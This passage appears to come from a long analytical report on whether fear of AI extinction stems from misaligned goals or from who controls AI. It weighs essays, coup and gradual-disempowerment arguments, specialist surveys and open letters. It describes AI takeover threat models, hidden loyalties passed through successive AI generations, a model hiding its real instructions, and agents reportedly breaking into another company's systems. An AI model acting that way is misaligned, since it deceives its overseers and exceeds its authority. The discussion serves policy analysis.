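To do that, it would have to show that AI would be no harder to restrain than a company. Corporations consist of people, who can resign, leak documents or testify in court, and governments can fine a company or break it up. A capable AI system might have none of these weaknesses. On the other hand, humanity has survived alongside large corporations for centuries, which is some reason to think that powerful systems with bad goals need not be fatal. But Markus Anderljung, who works on AI policy at the think tank GovAI, told Lovely that anyone who worries about capitalism today should worry even more about an economy run largely by AI systems trained to maximise profit.

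### Technical problems and market incentives

Sanders and Schneier try to sort AI's problems by their source. When AI systems mix up facts, miss the context or fall for stupid tricks, the problem is technical. Whether AI benefits people broadly, who pays for its energy and whether it takes content and revenue from publishers are questions of incentives in a capitalist system. In their example, the same AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or managers could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors.

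Some problems involve both a model's goals and its developers' choices. Sanders and Schneier class sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell people what they want to hear, as a technical problem, but they blame it on developers who choose to train models that please users. A wrong goal in a more powerful system could also be a technical problem that results from developers' choices.

They also say that society's choices about the technology and about the economic system around it are independent. If so, some problems with AI would remain after a change of economic system, and fear of those problems is not just fear of capitalism. The essay does not discuss extinction. If it did, it would presumably treat the difficulty of giving AI the right goals as a technical problem, and the race to release AI as a problem of incentives.

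Their recommendations are consistent with a concern about who controls AI. They want higher taxes on profits, strict antitrust enforcement and companies with duties to more than their majority shareholders. They do not want to slow AI down, and they criticise proposals to pause research for not addressing the larger social problems. Their preferred example is Apertus, an AI model that Swiss public institutions built on public computers powered by hydropower.

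### Extinction talk as marketing

Blix and Glimmer set out a "cynical take" in their introduction, which is that a product that might destroy humanity must be very powerful, and investors may hope to make money from that power. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a venture capital conference in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". They argue that fear also helps the companies because discrimination, mass surveillance and lost jobs look minor beside the survival of the species. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, told Lovely that she saw talk of existential risk as "a play to take all the air out of the room".

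If this is right, the executives with the most to gain from AI should warn about it most, especially when they need investors or want to avoid regulation. Evidence that they were calmer in private would also support it. The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harm would hold only if people who hear about extinction care less about present harm, which researchers have since tested in an experiment.

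Chiang considered the marketing claim in 2017 and found that it didn't fit the facts. He wrote that it would make sense for Mark Zuckerberg to issue the loudest warnings, since a monster on the horizon would distract people from what Facebook did with their data. But Zuckerberg, who had a great deal to gain from AI, was complacent about it. In 2016 he had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Other executives with a great deal to gain from AI have since made similar remarks. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

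Several other executives have stressed the danger. Musk has done so for years, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But Lovely found that most of the nearly 700 signatories were academics and only one ran a publicly traded company. No Meta executives signed, nor did any employees of Amazon, Apple or IBM. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, told him that fear of extinction was "a very anti-industry belief to have", because a company whose products might kill everyone should expect very strict regulation.

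In January 2023 Altman was still using the phrase "lights out", but in May he did not mention extinction when senators asked him about his worst fears, and in November he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct. Lovely observes that his statements changed as OpenAI came closer to making a profit. This timing counts against the view that companies use fear of AI to sell mature products. It fits better with the view that Altman used fear to attract money and staff and dropped it when it became a liability, but it fits equally well with the view that he was sincere and later changed his mind or took advice from his lawyers.

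Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies the harm that flawed AI systems already do, suggested a weaker version of the claim to Lovely. She said that if technology companies have to be villains, they would rather it be for something abstract and far in the future. This version requires only that companies prefer one kind of criticism to another, and Lovely finds it much more plausible than the idea that they want people to think their products could kill everyone.

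The claim that the warnings are marketing is mainly about the people who issue them. Blix and Glimmer recognise that it doesn't explain why the stories appeal to people with nothing to sell. If the marketing works, its audience will fear machines that turn on humanity, because the warnings describe such machines. That fear would have a commercial cause, but it would still be a fear of misaligned AI.

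### A writer on the left who accepts both worries

In his article for Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, Garrison Lovely complains that the left has been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone, and usually discusses only discrimination and lost jobs. He believes socialists who refuse to think about what future systems could do are giving up their say in decisions about AI.

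Lovely takes the argument from misaligned goals seriously and also thinks capitalism makes the danger worse. Google, for example, was so alarmed by a competitor's chatbot that it rushed to release its own, Bard, over the objections of staff who had called Bard "a pathological liar". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said he didn't think intentions particularly mattered under such intense competition.

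But some of the people Lovely describes have motives other than profit. Larry Page, one of Google's founders, reportedly sees superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution and considers it "speciesist" to try to protect humanity from it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, told Lovely that human intelligence could carry on "without meat humans". One developer at a leading AI company said its leaders wanted profit mostly as a way to raise funds, because they expected AI to make money unnecessary. Investors then pushed for profit in earnest, the developer said. People like these might build dangerous AI even in a less commercial world, though perhaps more slowly.

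In Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely wrote that it is "not exactly reassuring" when left-wing friends tell him capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. The cover story ends by describing the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity", and his 2026 book, *Obsolete*, concentrates on the attempt to build machines that replace human labour. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes the book as a study of political economy. Lovely still fears misaligned AI, so he holds a form of the mixed position.

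### Testing the projection claim

If fear of AI is really fear of corporations, people who are hostile to corporations should worry more about AI, and people should worry less about AI that is publicly owned. Chiang proposed something like the second test himself. In *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, a longer extract from the 2021 interview, he asks how much anyone would fear a new technology if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal health care and perhaps a basic income, and answers "much, much less". In his interview with Crockett, he also considered the opposite case, in which an AI system does exactly what its owner asks, and thought it would be bad news if the owner were ExxonMobil.

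Someone with a control concern would give those answers. But Chiang's examples in the Denmark case are about layoffs and corporate profits, and he does not expect superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity. Most people who worry about AI worry about something other than extinction, so he may well be right about "most fears" of AI. He could still be wrong about the people who do fear extinction.

Yudkowsky is one of those people, and public ownership would not reassure him. He told Lovely that he wants AI hardware in a limited number of data centres under international supervision, so that nobody, including governments and militaries, can build superintelligence. Carlsmith's figures suggest a less extreme answer, that reducing competition would remove much of the worry but still leave a good deal of it. His estimate fell from about 5% to about 2% in the illustration with less competition.

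A public owner can also face competition. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it still built biological weapons in a race with a rival and let anthrax escape from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Someone who still worried about AI after governments took over the companies might therefore fear competition between states rather than misaligned goals as such. The fairest test is whether that person would also worry about a trusted public laboratory that had no rival and worked as fast as the companies. Apertus cannot provide that test unless its developers build something as powerful as what the companies are trying to build.

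Hostility to corporations is a poor predictor of who fears extinction, at least among well-known writers and executives. Chiang, Blix and Glimmer, and Myers West are all severe critics of the technology industry, and none of them treats extinction by rogue AI as the main danger. Musk and Altman, who can hardly be hostile to corporations, have both warned of it. The 2017 version of Chiang's argument, in which capitalists see themselves in the machine, can explain Musk's fear, but it does not easily explain why Zuckerberg and Bezos, who are also capitalists, were not afraid. These are only a few people, though, and most of them have elaborate theories about AI. Members of the public might connect the two fears more directly, and polls on trust in AI companies are better evidence of that.

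The projection claim would be seriously weakened if people who trust AI companies feared extinction as much as people who don't, or if worried people said that a public laboratory working at the same speed would frighten them just as much. A link between distrust and fear would support the claim only weakly, because other things can produce the same link. Lovely is hostile to the companies and worried about extinction, so his answers to a survey would support the claim. Yet he says he was wary of people who worried about AI when he first came across them in 2017, because there was already so much avoidable suffering in the world.

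## Catastrophe from AI that obeys its owners, and how specialists weigh it

Chiang thought that an AI that does exactly what its owner asks would be bad if the owner were ExxonMobil. Some people who work on existential risk go further and conclude that AI could permanently disempower humanity even if every system did what it was told.

### Human takeover with AI

Even a dictator needs soldiers who are willing to shoot, officials who carry out orders, and workers who keep the economy running. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence on other people, so that a small group or even one person could seize a country and keep it. Hadshar also reviewed the evidence on misaligned AI in 2023.

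Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. But military robots might obey only their commander. A plotter would not need to control all of a country's forces, since coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions that could stop the rest from intervening. Afterwards, a general strike would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even use AI to replace the allies who had helped with the coup.

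A head of state might get such an army simply by insisting that military AI should obey him as commander-in-chief. If a foreign threat made the matter urgent, engineers might train the systems to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority.

The head of an AI company would have to be more secretive. Suppose she has replaced most of her researchers with AI systems that obey her. She can tell them to build a hidden loyalty to her into the next generation of AI, which builds it into the one after. Eventually the army buys robots that pass every security test but still obey her. An Anthropic experiment in January 2024 showed on a small scale that a model can hide its real instructions.

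Executives or officials could also keep the most capable AI for themselves. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. A few people with sole use of these copies could hack into robots the army already owned, or develop weapons without human engineers who might blow the whistle.

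Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give two reasons why a coup in one country could become an existential catastrophe. Rapid progress in AI might let the leading country dominate all the others, so whoever seized that country could go on to control the world. AI systems could then pursue the ruler's goals indefinitely.

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe would include a regime that nobody could ever bring down, but not everyone agrees. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commenter argued that humanity would "technically" fulfil its potential even if a billionaire took over the Earth and killed almost everyone, as long as AI still obeyed him and he had a very rich life. Another commenter called this disgusting. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that nobody can be trusted with so much power.

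In *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing the report, Davidson called the danger "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". He has also argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI doing so. A reader pointed out an awkward consequence of the opposite view, that AI takeover would be worse. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it, and a human dictator would end the race that makes AI takeover likely. Anyone who put the chance of AI takeover above 10% would have a reason to welcome the dictator. One reply was that measures against coups do not usually make AI takeover more likely. Audits for secret loyalties, for example, could also find misaligned goals.

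Some policies reduce one danger but increase the other. If a government merged all the leading AI developers into one project, that project would face less competition and could spend more on safety, but it would also have the monopoly that a plotter needs. Forethought recommends against a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Specialists' opinions of such a project would therefore be good evidence of which danger they fear more.

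### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that requires no plot by humans or machines. They start by observing that economies, cultures and governments currently serve people tolerably well. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human labour and thought. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without people.

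In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A shop sells coffee because its customers can pay for it, and most of them earn their money by working. If AI did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A company that relied on humans to make decisions might be too slow to compete with one that used AI. GDP could keep growing, but more and more of the economy would consist of AI systems supplying other AI systems.

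Governments also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives even autocrats a reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues say that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in public education, which helped turn both into democracies about two generations later. They contrast this with "rentier states", which get their income from oil or other natural resources. These states need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI profits might be in a similar position. It might also have AI police that could predict protests and prevent them.

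They make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that destroys the communities that believe in it usually disappears with them. If AI systems could write, spread and act on an ideology by themselves, it could survive without human followers, however harmful it was to people.

Kulveit and colleagues think that having the government tax AI and share out the proceeds would only move the problem, since citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. At first people might be richer than ever but have less influence. Later, AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they could not afford to live.

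*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the objection that giving decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It also suggests that people could deal with gradual problems as they appear, whereas by the time anyone notices a coup or an AI takeover, it may be too late to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would necessarily notice what was happening and work together to stop it. Economic growth could hide the loss of influence, and companies that profit from replacing workers could use those profits to influence politics.

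The risk depends heavily on whether AI would help people cooperate. If everyone had a brilliant and loyal AI adviser, they might organise to protect their influence. But each business owner's adviser might also recommend replacing staff with AI before a competitor did, which could be sound advice for each owner but disastrous for everyone if they all followed it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* also assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while humans lose their power. But tens of millions of people who had just lost their jobs could cause enough political upheaval to interrupt that progress while governments still needed their cooperation.

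### Nielsen's argument about power

Nielsen thinks the danger is the power that superintelligence would provide, whether humans or machines ended up using it. He does not think the fundamental question is whether AI will go rogue.

Nielsen's main example involves Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had attracted more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse, and police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, because it was not competent enough to do worse. Nielsen worries that superintelligence could provide the competence such a group lacks. He imagines a member of a similar cult asking a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola.

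Developers can train AI to refuse such requests, but Nielsen considers this protection unstable. Armies, open-source groups and people who want an unrestricted scientific tool will set different limits on what AI refuses. Safeguards are also easy to remove from a model that anyone can download. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain such a model to give far more help to someone trying to make a pandemic agent.

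The example is based on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that there may be some cheap, easily made technology that could end civilisation. If there is, the same research that leads to new medicines and materials might uncover it. Quantum mechanics, for instance, contributed to modern medicine and electronics but also to nuclear weapons. Superintelligence might make discoveries within years that would otherwise take centuries.

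Nielsen thinks the best objection is that societies usually solve the problems new technologies create as they come up. They could control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for genetic material and use AI for defence. He agrees that this approach will work well for a while, but doubts that institutions can keep up if AI improves very suddenly.

Nielsen says he is not claiming that rogue AI will never happen, and that misuse is not his only worry, although some people have read him that way. In a postscript, he also answered readers who thought he was against aligning AI at all. He compared alignment to arm strength for an Olympic swimmer, who needs strong arms but will not win any medals by thinking about nothing else. He also believes that alignment research can make the danger worse. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to be a popular product, which helped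 start a race between AI companies. He suspects that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

Nielsen also has a theory about why so many specialists concentrate on misaligned AI. He suggests that companies pay for alignment research because well-behaved products sell, so it comes to dominate the field, and people then mistake its dominance for importance. His evidence is mostly from conversations, and he acknowledges that the original arguments came largely from people outside the companies, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Company money may therefore explain why so many people work on alignment, but it doesn't explain well why the first of them started to worry. Comparing company employees with similar researchers elsewhere could test the theory.

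### How much misalignment each argument assumes

None of these three arguments depends on an AI system having a wrong goal. They differ in what would remove the danger, as the table shows. The last two columns are inferences from the arguments.

| Argument | Does it need misaligned AI? | If all AI obeyed its owners | If the leading developer were trustworthy but worked just as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
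| Carlsmith: AI seeks power | Yes | Danger disappears | Most of the danger remains |
| Forethought: human takeover | No | Danger remains or grows | Danger falls |
| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual disempowerment | No | Danger remains | Danger remains |
| Nielsen: destructive power | No | Danger remains | Danger remains unless nobody else can build it |

A person using AI to seize power is the clearest example of a concern about who controls AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a coup is possible whether or not developers solve alignment. But if the plotter's AI were secretly misaligned, the plotter might not stay in power for long, because the AI could seize power for itself. If the AI were obviously misaligned, the plotter would be less likely to use it. Permanent rule by one person therefore depends on AI that is at least aligned with that person.

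Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify because it involves people losing control of what AI systems do collectively, but does not require any of those systems to be misaligned. Kulveit and colleagues call an economy or a state "misaligned" when it stops giving people what they want, and they say this can happen even if each AI system successfully pursues the goals it was given.

This complicates the two tests that best separate the explanations. Someone who fears gradual disempowerment might be just as worried if all AI were guaranteed to be aligned, or if a trusted laboratory replaced the companies. A researcher might then wrongly look for a psychological or social cause, when the person is worried about what happens to any society that no longer needs human labour.

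Nielsen's argument shares one of these features, because making AI obedient does not help if some of the people it obeys want to destroy the world. It also conflicts with the argument about coups, because letting only one organisation have dangerous AI would keep it away from cults but help that organisation take over. Nielsen wants people to strengthen governance and defences across society instead of restricting dangerous AI to one organisation or making AI companies more powerful.

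### What specialists expected in 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them replied. The researchers had to suppose that an existential catastrophe had happened because of AI, and say how likely each of these scenarios was to have caused it:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly became capable of taking over the world.
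- Developers accidentally trained many AI systems to seek influence, and these systems later turned on humanity or took away its power.
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about, and humanity permanently lost some of its influence over the future.
- Humans fought a war that AI had caused or made worse.
- One or more people deliberately misused AI.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for an additional "other scenarios" option.

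The researchers disagreed widely, even though these medians are similar. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher, and 64% of the researchers gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Their median confidence in their answers was also low, at 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median researcher gave them a combined probability of 50%. War and misuse together got between 30% and 36% on average. This suggests that misaligned AI was the largest concern but far from the only one. The choice of options may have contributed to this result, though, because three of the six were about misaligned AI. A person who knew nothing and divided the probability equally would also have given misaligned AI 50%.

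Scott Alexander discussed the unpublished full results in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The median researcher put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Policy researchers were somewhat more concerned about war and misuse, while technical researchers were more concerned about misaligned AI. Alexander found the graphs hard to read, but thought the gap was something like 10% versus 15%, which is small in absolute terms. Working on a problem may make people more worried about it, or they may have chosen the work because they were already worried.

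The survey is now mainly of historical interest because the researchers answered it more than two years before ChatGPT came out and more than four years before the papers on coups and gradual disempowerment. Opinions were already changing when they answered, since 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the scenario of a single hostile AI system after entering the field.

### What specialists wanted in 2026

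*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives more recent answers, from attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The organisers collected the answers in February 2026 and published those of the 59 people who consented. Estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

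The question did not specify a cause, so these figures do not show how much of the risk people attributed to misaligned AI. One person mostly had in mind indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another held the mixed position. They wrote that "competition between companies and countries means we build superintelligence", and did not see how humans could keep control of something so much more intelligent.

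The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

| Problem | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Human takeover with AI | +0.78 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more for human takeover. In a separate question, respondents could choose up to three fields that most needed significant extra resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Many more chose advocacy and policy.

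The small negative score for misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) later. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and asked when there would be a 50% chance of it. The median answer was 2033. People who said 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while people who gave a later date leaned substantially towards spending less. The second group may expect researchers to solve alignment in time. If they came to expect AGI sooner, the average score could become positive without anyone changing their mind about how AI systems behave.

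### Worry and neglect

The organisers asked about changes to current spending, and the answers depend on how much people are already doing about each problem. So these results don't necessarily show that specialists now fear human dictators more than misaligned AI.

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens of people on many other risks. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance of takeover by misaligned AI and a 5% chance of human takeover, and that 1,000 people work on the first risk and 50 on the second. If the value of one more worker is proportional to the risk divided by the number of people already working on it, the results are 0.02 for misaligned AI (20 ÷ 1,000) and 0.1 for human takeover (5 ÷ 50). The next worker would therefore do five times as much good by working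 on human takeover, even though this person thinks takeover by misaligned AI is four times as likely.

These invented numbers show how respondents could have given their 2026 answers while worrying mainly about misaligned AI, though they could also have been worrying mainly about dictators. The survey is good evidence that specialists take human takeover seriously and think it has received too little attention, but weak evidence about which danger they fear more.

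80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, counts both loss of control and the use of AI to concentrate power among the world's most pressing problems. But its *Extreme power concentration* advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire. Hadshar, who wrote about this advice in *New 80k problem profile*, says that people who worry about concentrated power disagree about what form it will take. Some expect a gradual loss of power, while others expect a deliberate seizure and disagree about whether to fear the head of an AI company or a head of state more.

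Specialists may also have tactical reasons for emphasising human takeover. One person at the summit wanted more work on it partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand. Davidson similarly suggested that if evidence of misalignment does not persuade the world to slow down, the danger of coups might do so and achieve many of the same goals. People who follow this advice could talk mostly about dictators even though misaligned AI is their main concern.

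### Who was at the summit, and what they had read

Critics of the survey argued that the organisers had asked too narrow a group. One commented that the organisers had selected guests largely for sharing a particular set of views, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Influential members of this group had written memos calling for more attention to human takeover, and the organisers had put the memos on the reading list. He saw an echo chamber in which people read an argument by prominent colleagues, answered a survey, and then appeared in the results as leaders who agreed with each other.

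He also thought the question about resources was confusing. Some people might have assumed that the total could grow and voted for more of nearly everything. Others might have assumed a fixed total, so they had to take resources from one problem to give to another. The −0.14 for misaligned AI could be partly a result of such trade-offs.

Another critic listed five groups with distinctive views, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic researchers in machine learning. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Inviting more people from MIRI would probably have raised the score for misaligned AI, since its leaders consider extinction very likely. But the list also included people who study social and political dangers, so it is hard to say how a broader group would have answered.

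One of the organisers accepted that the guests were a selected group and that some had read the memos and the agenda before answering the survey, but he thought the critic had exaggerated the effect. The organisers recommended certain memos only at the beginning, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes instead. Memos about the dangers of aligned AI got a lot of votes, while some recommended ones got fewer. The organiser also thought it likely that many people had answered the survey before reading much, although he did not have complete data.

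The votes suggest that the attendees' interest in human takeover was genuine. But the attendees might have been less interested without the early recommendations, and specialists who were not at the summit may feel differently. Comparing answers given before the memos were available with those given afterwards would help with the first problem. To find out what the attendees feared most, the organisers could have asked each person how much of their risk estimate would remain if all AI reliably did what its owners wanted.

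## Open letters from 2023 to 2026 and what their signers feared

Thousands of people have signed open letters about the dangers of AI, while only 59 answered the summit survey. But the letters are limited evidence of what motivates concern, because a signature shows only that someone was willing to endorse words that, in most cases, someone else had written.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, usually called the pause letter, on 22 March 2023. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon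 Musk.

Some sentences in the institute's letter clearly express concern about misalignment. The institute warned of digital minds that "not even their creators" can reliably control. It asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation.

Other sentences are about what people do with AI. The institute asked whether machines should fill the media with propaganda and whether all jobs should disappear, "including the fulfilling ones". It then said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, which is a concern about who controls AI. But that sentence also covers the questions about nonhuman minds, so a reader could agree with it either because executives might use AI badly or because they might take risks with something nobody can control.

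The institute also wanted AI to become more "aligned" and more "loyal". Anyone who fears AI's owners would want to know to whom it would be loyal. The footnotes also mix concerns, citing Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI alongside a well-known 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues.

Most signers had no influence on the letter's wording. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other organisations, and everyone else first heard of it when asked to sign. The institute accepted that signers did not all agree with it "a hundred percent". The wording is therefore good evidence of the institute's fears, but not of the 27,565 signers' fears.

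### What early signers told two students

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the signers about their concerns. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Signers without time for an interview could fill in a long or short questionnaire. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

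Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole text.

They signed anyway because they thought AI development was moving too fast, the one point they all agreed on. Some hoped to help developers who wanted to be careful. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for caution. Others wanted to push regulators to act or get the public's attention. Vardi saw it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

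A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Struckman and Kupiec write that "a few" shared its focus on existential risk, but give no number. They name only James Koppel, who trains software engineers, as worrying most about that risk. He argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it. Vardi thought that "doomsday is not upon us" and that there were clear and present dangers to deal with.

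Most of the interviewees mentioned job losses. Vardi expected more convincing phishing emails. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, worried that criminals would clone people's voices to stage fake kidnappings, or use AI to make poisons that could kill large numbers of people. Phillip Isola of MIT was most worried about weapons. Reiner said that a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states. Several people feared that users would become too attached to chatbots. Apart from the worry about attachment, these are mostly concerns about who controls AI and how it is used, including misuse, power concentration and deployment for profit.

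However, Struckman and Kupiec trace nearly all of these fears to a technical problem, which is that nobody understands why the models do what they do. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), raised the problem of badly specified goals. This is a misalignment concern, but Struckman and Kupiec do not report that he expected it to lead to extinction. Counting every signer who mentioned alignment would therefore overestimate how many feared an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI.

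One item on the questionnaires came close to testing which explanation is right. Signers rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that unintentionally misaligned AI was a greater concern than maliciously applied AI. The students draw no conclusion from the answers. The item is limited because it contrasts misalignment only with malice, leaving out companies that mean no harm but put profit first, and because it does not mention extinction.

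### How far to trust the interviews

Nearly three-quarters of the people the students contacted did not contribute. Those who disagreed with parts of the letter may have been more eager to explain their views than those who agreed with all of it. The students admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They wrote the paper for a university course, and it was not peer reviewed. At least one person they quote, a retired Microsoft vice-president, had not signed the letter.

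Most of the interviews took place in April and May 2023, after weeks of public argument. Critics had accused the institute of dwelling on science-fiction dangers, and only a few famous signers, such as Musk, had received much attention. A professor who had signed alongside Musk may have wanted to play down talk of apocalypse. Interviewees also approved what the students wrote about them, so they could remove anything embarrassing. The students may have influenced the answers too, since they say they discussed the "immediate and non-theoretical" problems of AI with each signer.

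The study's handful of clear examples is enough to show that some experts signed a letter about existential risk for reasons other than fear of extinction, but it doesn't follow that most of the 27,565 signers had no such fear.

A signer may also have several reasons. In *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, O'Callahan (2023), a software engineer at Google, divided the letter's supporters into people who feared extinction from misaligned AI, people who feared mass unemployment and similar upheavals, and people who feared what criminals and armies would do with AI. He shared all three worries to some degree. He thought the possibility of extinction and the economic problems were each enough to justify the pause, so he would presumably still have signed if he had been persuaded that AI would always be aligned.

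### Three later statements

The organisers of later letters chose different words and made different requests.

| Text | Danger described | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that replace people, loss of control of civilisation | Stop training the most powerful systems for six months |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Extinction, with no cause given | Make reducing this risk a global priority |
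| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Many, from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI progress that outruns people's ability to understand or control the systems | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research |

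The Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, compares the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The pandemic comparison fits the fear of misaligned goals, because a pandemic can spread even if nobody wants it to. Nuclear war is closer to the fear about who controls AI and how it is used, since nuclear weapons are dangerous because they work as their owners intend.

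*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that this statement emphasised existential risk but did not call for restrictions. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, although none of them had signed the pause letter two months earlier. It is unlikely that all three began to fear extinction in those two months. They were probably willing to acknowledge the danger but not to stop their own work, so a missing signature is hard to interpret too.

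The Statement on Superintelligence, also from the Future of Life Institute, sets two conditions for lifting its proposed ban. One is that scientists agree superintelligence can be safe and controllable, which mainly addresses misalignment. The other is public support, which is about who gets to decide. Someone who cares about only one condition can still sign, because they see no harm in the other. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), one signer's reason was that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone on the planet. Another signer could have been thinking of civil liberties.

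*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed by current and former employees of AI companies, warns of risks ranging from entrenched inequality to loss of control and possible human extinction. Each signer could have had a different risk in mind, so the list leaves their individual motives as unclear as if the letter had named no risks.

Employees of AI companies published a more specific letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, shortly after news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its signers saw a real risk that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They also took the mixed position, adding that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone. But they asked only for tools that might be useful later, and one reason they gave was the need to "address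 emerging risks".

Nate Soares, who had signed the pause letter, suspected that this phrase was "doing double duty". He said readers would think of AI models breaking into other companies' computers, while signers would mean machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and that this was the right choice. He thought that leaving out the full scale of the threat let people sign without accepting a particular view of the risks, and that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

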